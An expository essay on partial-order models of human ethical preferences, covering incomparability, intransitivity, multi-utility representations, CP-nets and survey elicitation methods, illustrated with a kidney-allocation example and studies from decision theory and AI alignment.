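# Partial-Order Models of Human Ethical Preferences: Incomplete Comparisons and Intransitivity

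## What a partial-order model assumes about ethical judgement

A partial-order model of a person's ethical preferences records which options that person judges ethically better than which others. It may leave some pairs of options unranked, but the rankings it does contain must be transitive: a person who ranks A above B, and B above C, must also rank A above C. Economists and logicians developed the mathematics, mostly to drop the assumption that people can compare everything. More recently, the idea has been taken up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists partial orders among the alternatives to the usual practice of representing what a person wants with one numerical score. It argues that one score cannot represent someone who finds two options good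 in such different ways that the person cannot rank them.

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and three compatible patients. Amara would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has waited one year for it. Bruno would gain 16 years and has waited two. Celia would gain 13 years and has waited nine. A doctor on the hospital's panel judges it better to give the kidney to Amara than to Bruno, because four more years of life outweigh one more year of waiting. The doctor cannot say whether Celia's longer wait outweighs the extra years Amara or Bruno would gain, and does not consider her claim exactly equal to either of theirs. The doctor therefore ranks Amara above Bruno but does not rank Celia against either of them.

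### Preference as a relation between options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, in which they put one option above another. It doesn't specify how good either option is on its own or how large the gap between them is. In the kidney case, the options are the three possible allocations and the relation is "ethically better, in this doctor's judgement". That judgement can differ from what the doctor would enjoy. For example, a doctor who is fond of Bruno may still judge that Amara should have the kidney.

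Logicians usually define every comparison between two options using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, then A is strictly better (A ≻ B), and in the reverse case B is. If both hold, the relation is indifference (A ∼ B), the judgement that the options are exactly equal. If neither holds, the options are incomparable.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person judges at least one to be at least as good as the other. Options are called incomparable when the person judges neither to be, whatever the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that reflection or better information would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing would close because the person cannot put the competing considerations on one footing. The doctor's difficulty over Celia might be any of these. One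 common test is to improve one of the options slightly, which must break the tie if the two were exactly equal.

If ≽ is transitive, then "better than" and "exactly equal to" are transitive too. An option that is better than one of two exactly equal options must also be better than the other. Transitivity also rules out cycles, which are chains of strict judgements that return to their start, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

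Different combinations of these requirements have their own names.

| Name | Transitive? | May leave pairs unranked? | May two different options be exactly equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total preorder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total order | Yes | No | No |

A strict partial order keeps only the "better than" judgements of a partial order. The difference between a preorder and a partial order matters little in practice, because treating exactly equal options as a single option turns a preorder into a partial order. The term "partial-order model" covers both.

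### Three patients, 27 patterns

Without exact ties, each pair of patients can be ranked one way, ranked the other way, or left unranked. Three patients make three pairs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns of judgement. Sorting the patterns by the number of ranked pairs shows which ones a partial-order model can represent.

| Ranked pairs | Patterns | Partial orders | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
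| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two | 12 | 6 | 6 broken chains |
| Three | 8 | 6 | 2 cycles |
| Total | 27 | 19 | 8 |

Under transitivity, two linked judgements imply a third, so the rule has no effect when at most one pair is ranked. The doctor ranks Amara over Bruno and leaves Celia unranked against both, which is one of the six patterns with a single ranked pair.

When two pairs are ranked, one patient is in both. If that patient is better than both of the others (three patterns) or worse than both (three more), nothing follows about the remaining pair, which may stay unranked. The other six patterns are broken chains, in which A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are unranked. A second doctor might produce a broken chain by ranking patients on years gained but declining to compare any two whose waits differ by eight years or more. That doctor ranks Amara above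 Bruno (waits one year apart) and Bruno above Celia (seven years apart), but will not compare Amara with Celia (eight years apart).

With all three pairs ranked, six of the eight patterns are ordinary rankings from first to third, and two are cycles, one in each direction. A third doctor could rank these patients in a cycle by following a rule that sounds sensible. The doctor compares years gained if the difference is at least five years, and otherwise compares time waited. Bruno then ranks above Amara, because their gains are only four years apart and he has waited longer. Celia ranks above Bruno for the same reason. But Amara ranks above Celia, because she would gain seven more years.

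Allowing people to leave pairs unranked therefore increases the number of acceptable patterns from 6 to 19, and neither cycle is among the 13 additions. It also makes a new fault possible, the broken chain, which can occur only when a pair is left unranked. The second doctor could repair her broken chain by adding the missing judgement, Amara over Celia, and keeping everything else. The third doctor, whose judgements form a cycle, has none to add and would have to reverse one or withdraw at least two, because withdrawing only one would leave a broken chain.

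Allowing exact ties makes little difference. Each pair then has four possibilities instead of three, which gives 64 patterns. Of these, 29 are preorders: the same 19 as before, nine in which two patients tie and the third is ranked above both, below both or against neither, and one in which all three tie.

### One utility function or several

A utility function assigns each option a number, so that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's number is at least as high. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as high" is transitive, so a pattern of judgements that lacks either property has no utility function. The third doctor's cycle would require Bruno's number to exceed Amara's, Amara's to exceed Celia's, and Celia's to exceed Bruno's, which is impossible. The first doctor's pattern has no utility function either, because Celia must get some number. If it is higher or lower than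 Amara's, the function ranks a pair that the doctor left unranked. If it is the same as Amara's, the function wrongly reports that the two are exactly equal, and it also puts Celia above Bruno.

For a finite list of options, the two properties are also enough, because each option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as. Infinite sets need a further condition.

The economist Robert Aumann asked how much of the theory survives without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. His substitute was a function that works in one direction only: whenever A is better than B, A gets the higher number, but a higher number need not mean better. Years gained is such a function for the first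 doctor. It puts Amara above Bruno, correctly, and it also puts both above Celia, which reflects no judgement of the doctor's. Someone who had only the numbers could not tell which differences to take seriously. (The mathematics needed a repair as well. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of the theorems was false as stated and gave conditions under which it holds.)

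A set of functions avoids the loss. A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number. Two functions are enough for the first doctor. One counts only years of life gained, and the other adds two points for each year waited.

| | Amara | Bruno | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained only | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Years gained plus twice the years waited | 22 | 20 | 31 |

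Amara is ahead of Bruno in both rows. Celia comes last in the first row and top in the second, so she is unranked against both Amara and Bruno.

Every preorder has a representation of this kind (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024, *Partial representations of orderings*). To construct one, define a function for each option Z that gives 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to the rest. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity ensures that A scores 1 wherever B does. If A is not at least as good as B, the function for B gives B a 1 and A a 0. This construction has little practical use because it needs as many functions as there are options, whereas a model-builder wants a few functions that also apply to new cases, such as a new patient.

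Transplants can fail, so real options are closer to lotteries over outcomes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the central result for lotteries in 2004. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) summarises it as a unanimity rule among several von Neumann–Morgenstern functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Besides transitivity, the result assumes independence and a form of continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity means that a ranking that holds throughout a series of ever closer lotteries also holds in the limit. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) showed that a standard version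 of continuity is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, as it does for a hospital with a finite list of outcomes, but may not be enough when the space has more.

Nobody can recover a unique list of the doctor's values from the comparisons alone, because many different sets of functions produce the same ranking. For example, adding a third function that averages the doctor's two rows above gives Amara 21, Bruno 18 and Celia 22, and changes no judgement. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers two readings of the functions. They can be one person's separate values, as when a car buyer weighs price, fuel efficiency, safety and style, or the competing preferences of several agents who act as one decision-maker, as in a committee. The ranking is compatible with both readings and requires neither.

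A set of functions cannot produce preference cycles or other violations of transitivity under this rule, because if every function puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every function puts A at least as high as C. Bosi and colleagues conclude that any relation with such a representation must be a preorder. Replacing one utility function with several therefore relaxes only the assumption of completeness.

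### Steps too small to notice

Transitivity of "exactly equal" is harder to believe than transitivity of "better". Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the standard theory assumes that people discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, which they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker calls every cup equal to its neighbour but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, a doctor might compare a row of patients who have all waited equally long, where the first is expected to gain 20 years, the last 16, and each a day less than the one before. The doctor may see no ethical difference between neighbours but a clear one between the first patient and the last.

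Luce called this kind of ranking a semiorder. Its simplest form has a utility function and a fixed threshold, and A is better than B only when A's utility exceeds B's by more than the threshold. Strict judgements remain transitive, because if A beats B and B beats C, each by more than the threshold, then A beats C by more than twice the threshold. Only "no noticeable difference" is not transitive, since A can be within the threshold of B, and B within the threshold of C, while A and C differ by more than the threshold.

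A preorder cannot record neighbouring cups as exactly equal, because equality is transitive and the first cup would then equal the last. The drinker's strict judgements alone do form a strict partial order, so a partial-order model can represent them, but it must leave neighbouring cups unranked, just as it leaves Amara and Celia unranked. If three cups are spaced so that the drinker can tell only the first from the third, the model ranks those two and leaves the middle cup unranked against both. The first doctor's judgements have the same pattern, with Celia in place of the middle cup. The strict partial order is therefore the same whether the options are too close to tell apart or are good in ways the doctor cannot weigh against each other.

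*Preference Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) describes the logician Sören Halldén's distinction between two senses of "equally good". In the negative sense, two options are equally good if neither is better. In the positive sense, they are equally good only if they beat, and are beaten by, the same options. Neighbouring cups are all equal in the negative sense, but some are not equal in the positive sense. Amara and Celia are also equal only in the negative sense, since Amara beats Bruno and Celia does not. A strict partial order records only the negative sense.

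A fourth patient can sometimes separate the two cases. Suppose Daniel has waited nine years, like Celia, and has ten years to gain. Celia beats Daniel on both of the doctor's functions, while Daniel is unranked against Amara and Bruno. The doctor now ranks Amara over Bruno and Celia over Daniel, but ranks no one in either pair against anyone in the other. No semiorder has this pattern, because if Amara beats Bruno and Celia beats Daniel by more than a fixed threshold, whichever of Amara and Celia has the higher utility must also beat the loser in the other pair. The pattern therefore rules out a single scale with a fixed threshold as the whole explanation. It does not establish that the values are incomparable, since a doctor short of information could also produce it.

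### What it means to capture someone's preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. A claim that partial orders capture human ethical preferences could be about any of these, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may be that the model describes people's judgements. We can then test it by letting people leave pairs unranked and checking whether their comparisons fall among the 19 patterns rather than the other 8. Some evidence suggests that people sometimes make cyclic comparisons, though how often is disputed.

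A partial-order model may be meant to predict choices, but a partial order cannot do this by itself. The panel has to give the kidney to someone, and the order does not specify whether the doctor will pick Amara or Celia. An observer who sees the doctor pick Celia and writes down "Celia is better" has recorded a judgement the doctor never made. Most machine-learning work assumes a noisy version of utility maximisation, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its utility. Under this assumption, an even split between two options means they have equal utility. Suppose the doctor splits evenly between Amara and Celia, and also between Bruno and Celia, but nearly always picks Amara over Bruno. No assignment of utilities fits all three patterns. A partial order can accommodate them if it is combined with a rule for choosing between unranked options, but much of the prediction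 then comes from that rule.

The third meaning concerns what a system should do on a person's behalf. Evidence that people are intransitive does not settle this question, because their lapses may be errors that a system should not copy. McCarthy and colleagues quote Aumann's view that all the axioms of expected utility are implausible as descriptions, but that completeness alone is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Partial-order models likewise drop completeness and keep transitivity. Even a perfect description of a person's preferences would not settle what a system should aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who favour richer models of preference, also argue that AI systems should answer to norms suited to their social role rather than to anyone's preferences. On that view, a hospital's allocation software could be wrong to follow a doctor's ranking even if it had recorded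 that ranking perfectly.

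## Building a partial order from ethical values

Asking a doctor to compare every pair of patients soon becomes impractical, because 20 patients make 190 pairs. Most methods instead derive the comparisons from something smaller, such as a list of values or a few general rules. Whether the resulting order is transitive then depends on the method as well as the doctor.

### Unanimity across values

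Under the unanimity rule, A ranks above B if A is at least as good as B on every value and better on at least one. Suppose the transplant panel cares about years of life gained, time waited, and how hard it would be to find another kidney for the patient, measured by the share of donors whose kidneys the patient's immune system would reject. Daniel, the fourth patient, has waited as long as Celia but would gain fewer years of life.

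| | Years gained | Years waited | Donors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| Celia | 13 | 9 | 30% |
| Daniel | 10 | 9 | 30% |

Celia ranks above Daniel because she would gain more and they are otherwise equal. Amara is not ranked above or below either of them. She would gain more than both and is harder to match, but they have waited longer.

Each value ranks the patients by a number, so the rule is transitive for the same reason that a ranking built from several utility functions is.

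The drawback is that the rule ignores the size of every difference. If one patient would gain 20 more years than another but had waited one day less, the rule would leave the two unranked. It also cannot reproduce the first doctor's judgement that Amara should come before Bruno, since Bruno had waited a year longer. The two functions in the earlier example reproduced it because they included a judgement about trade-offs: a year of waiting counts for somewhere between nothing and two years of life. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point about preferences between features. If someone prefers one value of each of two features, the option with both preferred values is best and the option with neither is worst, but those separate preferences cannot settle which of the two mixed options is better.

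Adding values makes the order sparser. If each value gave an independent, random ranking of patients without ties, three rankings would agree on a given pair one time in four, and ten would agree one time in 512. The decline is slower when the rankings tend to agree, but a panel that lists every relevant consideration may still end up with an order that ranks almost no pairs of patients.

### Why a majority of values can cycle

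An obvious way to rank more pairs is to let a majority of values decide. Consider three new patients.

| | Years gained | Years waited | Donors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 18 | 3 | 40% |
| Farid | 15 | 8 | 10% |
| Grace | 12 | 6 | 70% |

Elena beats Farid on years gained and difficulty of matching. Farid beats Grace on years gained and waiting. Grace beats Elena on waiting and difficulty of matching. Each wins by two values to one, so ranking the patients by majority produces a cycle. Requiring unanimity leaves all three pairs unranked, because each patient beats each of the others on at least one value.

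This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with values in place of voters. Elena ranks above Farid on two values and Farid ranks above Grace on two, but the two pairs share only years gained. That is the only value on which Elena must rank above Grace. Grace can rank above Elena on the other two, which would give Grace the majority.

Requiring a larger majority helps only partly. Suppose there are four values, and one option ranks above another only if at least three values favor it. Two values order the options A, B, C from best to worst, one orders them C, A, B, and one orders them B, C, A. A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one, but the values split evenly between A and C, so the ranking is not transitive and therefore not a partial order. With four options, three-to-one majorities can also form a cycle. Once there are at least as many options as values, only requiring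 unanimity rules out every cycle.

A cycle of this kind comes from the rule that the model-builder chose for combining values, so it is not evidence about anyone's judgement. The panel might never have compared Elena, Farid and Grace as whole cases, and might rank them from first to third if asked.

### CP-nets

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, replaces the list of values with rules that each give a preference about one feature. The builder describes options by their features, asks which other features each preference depends on, and then asks for the preference under each combination of those features. Every rule holds "other things equal", so it compares only options that differ in that one feature.

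*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to social rules. In its example, a town's mayor forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog anyway, and forbids fences around all other houses. The fence rules depend on whether the house has a dog, but the ban on dogs is unconditional. Together, these rules rank all four combinations of dog and fence.

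| Rank | House | Why it ranks above the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No dog, no fence | Without a dog, a fence is worse |
| 2 | No dog, fence | A dog is worse, with a fence in both cases |
| 3 | Dog, fence | With a dog, having no fence is worse |
| 4 | Dog, no fence | |

Suppose a rule forbids keeping a dog, but anyone who keeps one must build a fence. Logicians call the duty to build the fence a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only to people who have already broken a rule. A theory that divides situations only into ideal and non-ideal cannot express this duty, since a house with a dog is non-ideal with or without a fence. A ranking can express it by placing a house with a dog and a fence above one with a dog and no fence.

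The table also includes a ranking the mayor may not have intended. Houses 2 and 3 each break one rule, but the one with the needless fence ranks higher. Boutilier and colleagues note that the "other things equal" reading automatically gives a feature priority over the features that depend on it.

A few rules can settle many comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These five preferences cover eight possible dinners, which make 28 pairs. The rules rank 12 pairs directly, and transitivity ranks another 15. The only unranked pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine versus fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

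The 15 inferred rankings depend on the assumption that the diner has a complete ranking of the options. Boutilier and colleagues define a preference ranking as complete and transitive, and one option ranks above another in the CP-net only if it does so in every such ranking that fits the rules. This is unanimity again, across possible rankings instead of values, and it is transitive for the same reason. A pair is unranked when the five rules don't determine which option the diner ranks higher. The first doctor's difficulty over Celia is different if the doctor has no complete ranking.

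Calegari and colleagues distinguish indifference from two kinds of incomparability. The mayor explicitly allows people to keep a cat or not, which they model as indifference, but the rules omit bobcats, which they model as incomparability. Adding bobcats to the example gives eight kinds of house and leaves 16 of the 28 pairs unranked, because nothing connects houses with a bobcat to houses without one. Even a house that breaks no rule but has a bobcat is unranked against a house with an unfenced dog and no bobcat. They call this strong incomparability and attribute it to missing information. Weak incomparability occurs when a person has given preferences about every feature but not about how to trade them off, and they expect it to be easier to fix. They treat both kinds as gaps the person has yet to fill, so neither kind describes someone who has considered the whole comparison and still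 finds neither option better.

### Checking the order and avoiding loops

A CP-net with n yes-or-no features covers 2ⁿ options, so 20 features give more than a million. Finding the best option is still easy if the dependencies between features don't form a loop. The software starts with the features that don't depend on any others, gives each its preferred value, and then moves on to the features that depend on them.

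Comparing two given options, known as checking dominance, is much harder. The software has to find a chain of single changes from one option to the other, each of which makes things worse. The chain may have to change a feature and later change it back. For example, a dinner of meat, fish soup and red wine differs from one of fish, fish soup and white wine only in the main course and the wine, yet the shortest chain from the first to the second has four steps. It switches to vegetable soup, then to a fish main, then to white wine, and finally back to fish soup. With many features, the search can become very long. This matters for ethical uses, where a person may want to know whether one available action is worse than another, rather than what the ideal action would be.

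Boutilier and colleagues prove that a CP-net without dependency loops always fits at least one complete, transitive ranking, so its preferences can never form a cycle. A CP-net with loops can produce one. Suppose a surgeon has made an error, and someone holds two rules about apologies. The surgeon should apologise exactly when the hospital does, so that neither takes the blame alone. The hospital should apologise if the surgeon does not, and otherwise leave it to the surgeon. These preferences form a cycle, because an apology from the surgeon alone is better than two apologies, two are better than one from the hospital alone, one from the hospital is better than none, and none is better than one from the surgeon alone. If instead each party should apologise exactly when the other does, the rules still form a loop but produce no cycle, because two apologies and none are both better than one.

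Indifference can make preferences inconsistent even when the dependencies between features form no loop. Suppose the mayor doesn't mind whether people have cats, but says that houses with cats should have a cat flap and other houses should not. Other things equal, a house with a cat and a flap is better than one with a cat and no flap, which is exactly as good as one with neither. A house with neither is better than one with a flap and no cat, which is exactly as good as one with both. This ranks a house with a cat and a flap above itself. The contradiction comes from reading "I don't mind about cats" as holding for every fixed arrangement of flaps. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two features as one, or allowing each to depend on the other.

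They restrict most of their work to networks without loops, partly because they found it hard to think of sensible networks with loops. They argue that a loop implies that all its features are equally important, which is unusual. But they also give a counterexample from web design, where the best way to present each part of a page depends on how its neighbours are presented.

Because of this restriction, a CP-net can miss cycles in a person's judgements. The third doctor, who ranked Amara, Bruno and Celia in a cycle, could agree that more years gained are better when waits are equal, and that a longer wait counts in a patient's favour when gains are equal. Those two rules form a consistent CP-net that leaves all three patients unranked. The doctor's cycle involves patients who differ in both respects, and the rules of a CP-net don't compare such patients directly.

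### Ethical priorities and the queue study

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a method, developed with Andrea Loreggia and Kristen Brent Venable, that uses two CP-nets, one for what a person wants and one for ethical priorities. The software estimates how far apart the two resulting orders are. If the distance is below a threshold, it follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it works down the person's preference order until it reaches an option within a second threshold of the ethical one. For example, a driver who wants to get home fast might get the fastest route that is still acceptably safe.

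The method's advantage is that software can compare preferences and ethics directly, because both have the same form. But to measure the distance between two partial orders, someone has to make decisions that neither order contains, such as how much a disagreement about a serious harm counts relative to one about a minor courtesy, and how to treat pairs that are ranked in one network but not in the other. The method also takes the ethical order as given, and Rossi and Mattei leave open whose principles it should contain.

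Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, recruited 407 participants online in 2020 and analysed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in one queue, either at a deli (12 scenarios), for a bathroom (seven) or at airport security (six). In every scenario someone had a reason to skip the queue, and the participant answered yes or no when asked if skipping was acceptable. Participants also rated the effects of skipping on the person doing it and the people waiting, the effects if everyone in that position skipped, and how likely the situation was.

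No simple rule explained the answers. About one in seven people objected to a diner skipping the queue to replace a dropped spoon, 44% to a diner skipping it to get more tap water, and nearly four in five to someone skipping it to order a sandwich. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. The benefit to the person skipping the queue had little influence.

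To model these answers, Awad and colleagues added two kinds of feature to CP-nets. Scenario features describe the situation, evaluation features hold the participant's ratings, and the only preference is between "acceptable" and "not acceptable". The most accurate version sorts each rating into one of four bands and finds the most common verdict on the same scenario among people whose rating fell in that band. It then takes the majority of those verdicts across the ratings and breaks ties with the most common verdict for that setting.

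This version predicted 78.7% of the answers not used to fit it. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did equally well, and the three other methods scored between 71% and 77%. Based on the published approval rates, always guessing the most common answer to each scenario would be right about 72% of the time, though this comparison is rough because those rates appear to cover about 400 people rather than 301. The ratings therefore add perhaps seven percentage points, which is useful evidence that people weigh consequences and fairness when they decide whether to break a rule.

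Under the model's definitions, two outcomes are comparable only if they belong to the same scenario and have the same ratings. Each group of comparable outcomes therefore has two members, "acceptable" and "not acceptable". Transitivity has no effect on groups of fewer than three, so the resulting partial order is not evidence that people's ethical preferences form one. Majority rule also cannot produce a cycle between two options, though it could if there were a third answer, such as "acceptable if the people waiting agree".

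All 25 scenarios are incomparable with one another for the same reason. The model therefore cannot represent the judgement that skipping the queue for a sandwich is worse than skipping it for a spoon, although the approval rates suggest that most people would make it. Awad and colleagues never asked participants whether the scenarios were comparable. They justify the separation on the grounds that a decision-maker does not control which scenario arises. That is a reasonable way to organise a decision, but "incomparable" in this sense has little to do with hard ethical choices. The paper is also inconsistent about the term. The main text describes being at the airport and being elsewhere as incomparable for an imaginary traveller, while a caption also describes the traveller as indifferent between them.

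An earlier version, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), describes the project as a study of what people think is right or wrong, not of what is actually right or wrong. A system that copied the model would follow the most common opinion among people with similar ratings, which may not be the opinion of the person it serves.

### From ranked values to ranked norms

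Some methods rank rules instead of outcomes. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) derives a ranking of sets of norms from a ranking of values. Its example is an airport border with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six promote safety through identity cards, passports, security checks and customs forms. Some norms cannot go together. For instance, free crossing excludes all the others, and nobody needs to show both a passport and an identity card.

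The method first ranks the groups of norms that support each value in the same order as the values. It then ranks individual norms, putting those that support the most important value on top. Finally, it ranks every possible set of norms by how many norms each contains from the top level, breaking ties by the next level, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The software picks the highest-ranked set whose members are compatible.

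Two axioms govern the last step. A single norm must rank above any set made up entirely of less important norms, and adding a norm must never make a set worse. Transitivity is not a separate axiom because rankings are defined as transitive and complete. Serramia and colleagues explicitly choose complete rankings because partial orders would leave some pairs unranked. Their method is therefore an alternative to a partial-order model, although it does not require numerical input.

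The new method is meant to correct its designers' earlier approach, which gave free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Three compatible safety norms then added up to 3 and outweighed free crossing, even though the decision-maker had ranked free movement first. The new method chooses free crossing, but no number of safety norms could outweigh it, however slight the decision-maker's preference for free movement.

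Completeness matters most for someone who cannot rank free movement against safety. Such a person has to choose one or declare them equal. If they declare them equal, all seven norms have the same rank, and the method selects the largest compatible set, which consists of a security check, a customs form and one identity document. It selects the same set for someone who puts safety first. Declaring the two values equal therefore favours safety, because the list happens to contain more safety rules.

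### Values as preferences between states

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues define a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. For each value and each person, every pair of states gets a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means the second state is better, a negative number means it is worse, and zero means the two are equally preferred. Because every pair has a number, no pair is incomparable. In a footnote, Sierra and colleagues accept that their focus on consequences "eventually commits to commensurable values".

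They do not require the numbers to be transitive. One way they suggest of combining several values is to average their numbers, which can bring back the majority cycle among the three transplant patients. Suppose each value gives 1 to the patient it favours in each pair and −1 to the other. The average then favours Elena over Farid, Farid over Grace, and Grace over Elena, each by one third. The cycle would disappear if each value first scored the patients separately and the preference between two patients were the difference in their scores, because averaging would then give each patient one overall score.

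The definition does not require that comparing two states give the same result in both directions. Sierra and colleagues illustrate their model with a repeated game in which two players accumulate points. One of their four definitions of a preference for equality multiplies a player's relative gain by how equal the new state is. Moving from five points each to six for this player and none for the other scores zero, because the new state is completely unequal, so the two states count as equally good. Moving in the opposite direction scores −1/6, so the unequal state counts as better. This contradiction never arises in the game, because players cannot lose points, but it would matter in a setting where states can change back.

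Sierra and colleagues use these numbers to measure how well a norm fits a value, by averaging the preference for each new state over the one before it. They compared three tax rules using 20,000 simulated runs of ten games. The measure can mislead when preferences are cyclic. A world that moved from Farid's allocation to Elena's, then to Grace's and back to Farid's would score one third at every step, so the norm behind it would look steadily beneficial even though the world had returned to where it started.

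### Questions that cannot reveal a cycle

A builder can also exclude intransitive patterns through the choice of questions. The simplest way is to ask for a score out of 100 for each patient. These scores can't form a cycle, but they also don't let anyone leave a pair unranked. Asking for a range instead of a single score makes unranked pairs possible. If A ranks above B only when A's lowest score exceeds B's highest, the order is always transitive, and patients whose ranges overlap stay unranked relative to each other.

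Ranges still cannot represent some partial orders. They cannot reproduce the first doctor's ranking of Amara above Bruno and Celia above Daniel, with no ranking between the pairs, for the same reason that a single scale with a fixed threshold could not.

Another approach keeps the pairwise questions but skips any whose answer transitivity already implies. A standard sorting procedure can order 20 patients with at most 69 questions instead of 190, which saves a busy doctor a lot of time. Skipping questions does no harm if the doctor's judgements are transitive. If they are not, the result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the third doctor compares Bruno with Amara, then Celia with Bruno. The software records Celia first, Bruno second and Amara third, and skips the question that would have shown that the doctor puts Amara above Celia. Starting with a different two of the three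 comparisons would have put Bruno or Amara first.

Inference can also override a refusal to compare. The second doctor ranked Amara above Bruno and Bruno above Celia but declined to compare Amara with Celia. Software that fills in the third ranking produces a valid partial order but erases the doctor's refusal. Someone who believes that "ethically better" must be transitive may see this as a correction. Even so, the finished order is not evidence that the doctor's judgements were transitive, because the software would have produced a transitive order from any set of answers. To get such evidence, the builder would have to ask some of the skipped questions and count how often the answers contradict the inferred rankings.

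## Asking for ethical comparisons without forcing an answer

Most studies of ethical preferences use forced choice, in which people see two options and must pick one. A doctor asked to compare two patients this way has no way to refuse, so there is no refusal for software to override.

Suppose a survey asks the first doctor about all three pairs, and the doctor ranks Amara above Bruno but cannot rank Celia against either. The doctor picks Amara over Bruno and answers the other two questions at random, so there are four equally likely sets of answers. Three of them look like ordinary rankings, with Celia first, second or last. In the fourth, the doctor picks Celia over Amara and Bruno over Celia, which completes a cycle. A doctor whose judgements fit a partial order would therefore appear to have cyclic preferences one time in four, and none of the four sets matches what the doctor thinks.

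Asking again makes the doctor look less consistent, because each answer about Celia has an even chance of reversing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices. This matters for oversight because, in the paper's model, an AI assistant always defers to a fully rational person but defers to an error-prone one only if it represents its own uncertainty about what that person wants.

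The argument assumes that the person may choose differently each time a question is repeated. A doctor who always settles hard cases the same way, say by picking the younger patient, would give consistent answers, so repeating the questions would not show which answers were real judgements.

Forced choice also adds errors when options differ by too little for the person to notice. Benavoli and colleagues compare a standard model of noisy choice with one in which the person can decline whenever the difference in utility is below a fixed limit. When the difference equals that limit, the noisy chooser picks the worse option about 24% of the time. They distinguish these small differences from incomparability, which they attribute to having more than one utility function.

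### Four sets of answers

A survey can offer more than two answers, and each addition removes one ambiguity.

| Answers offered | What the first doctor can say about Amara and Celia | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Only an arbitrary pick | Whether the doctor had any preference |
| A, B or equal | "Equal", or an arbitrary pick | Whether "equal" means equal or undecided |
| A, B or undecided | "Undecided" | Why the doctor is undecided |
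| A, B, indifferent or conflicted | "Conflicted" | Whether more thought or information would help |

A tie option on its own can introduce contradictions. If the doctor answers "equal" for both pairs that include Celia, those answers imply that Amara and Bruno are equal too, which contradicts the doctor's one firm judgement.

The wording of an indecision option also matters. Several studies offer a coin flip, which decides who gets the kidney but doesn't record who has the better claim. Someone might choose it because the claims are equal, because they conflict, or because one is slightly better but not by enough to settle who lives. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people must choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but when they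 can flip a coin, most do. The forced choices alone would hide that most people would rather not act on this difference.

### What people do when they can flip a coin

In their first experiment, McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups 15 kidney-allocation questions. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while the other group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so for 30% of its answers.

If people flip a coin only when they have no leaning at all, the forced group should look like the other group with its coin flips split evenly between the patients. It did not. The more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the forced votes. Splitting the coin flips evenly gives that patient 77%, and throwing them away gives 89%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the would-be coin flippers must have sided with the majority when they had to choose. Their forced answers were therefore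 weaker evidence than other people's, but they weren't random. (The significance test pools 15 answers from each person, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.)

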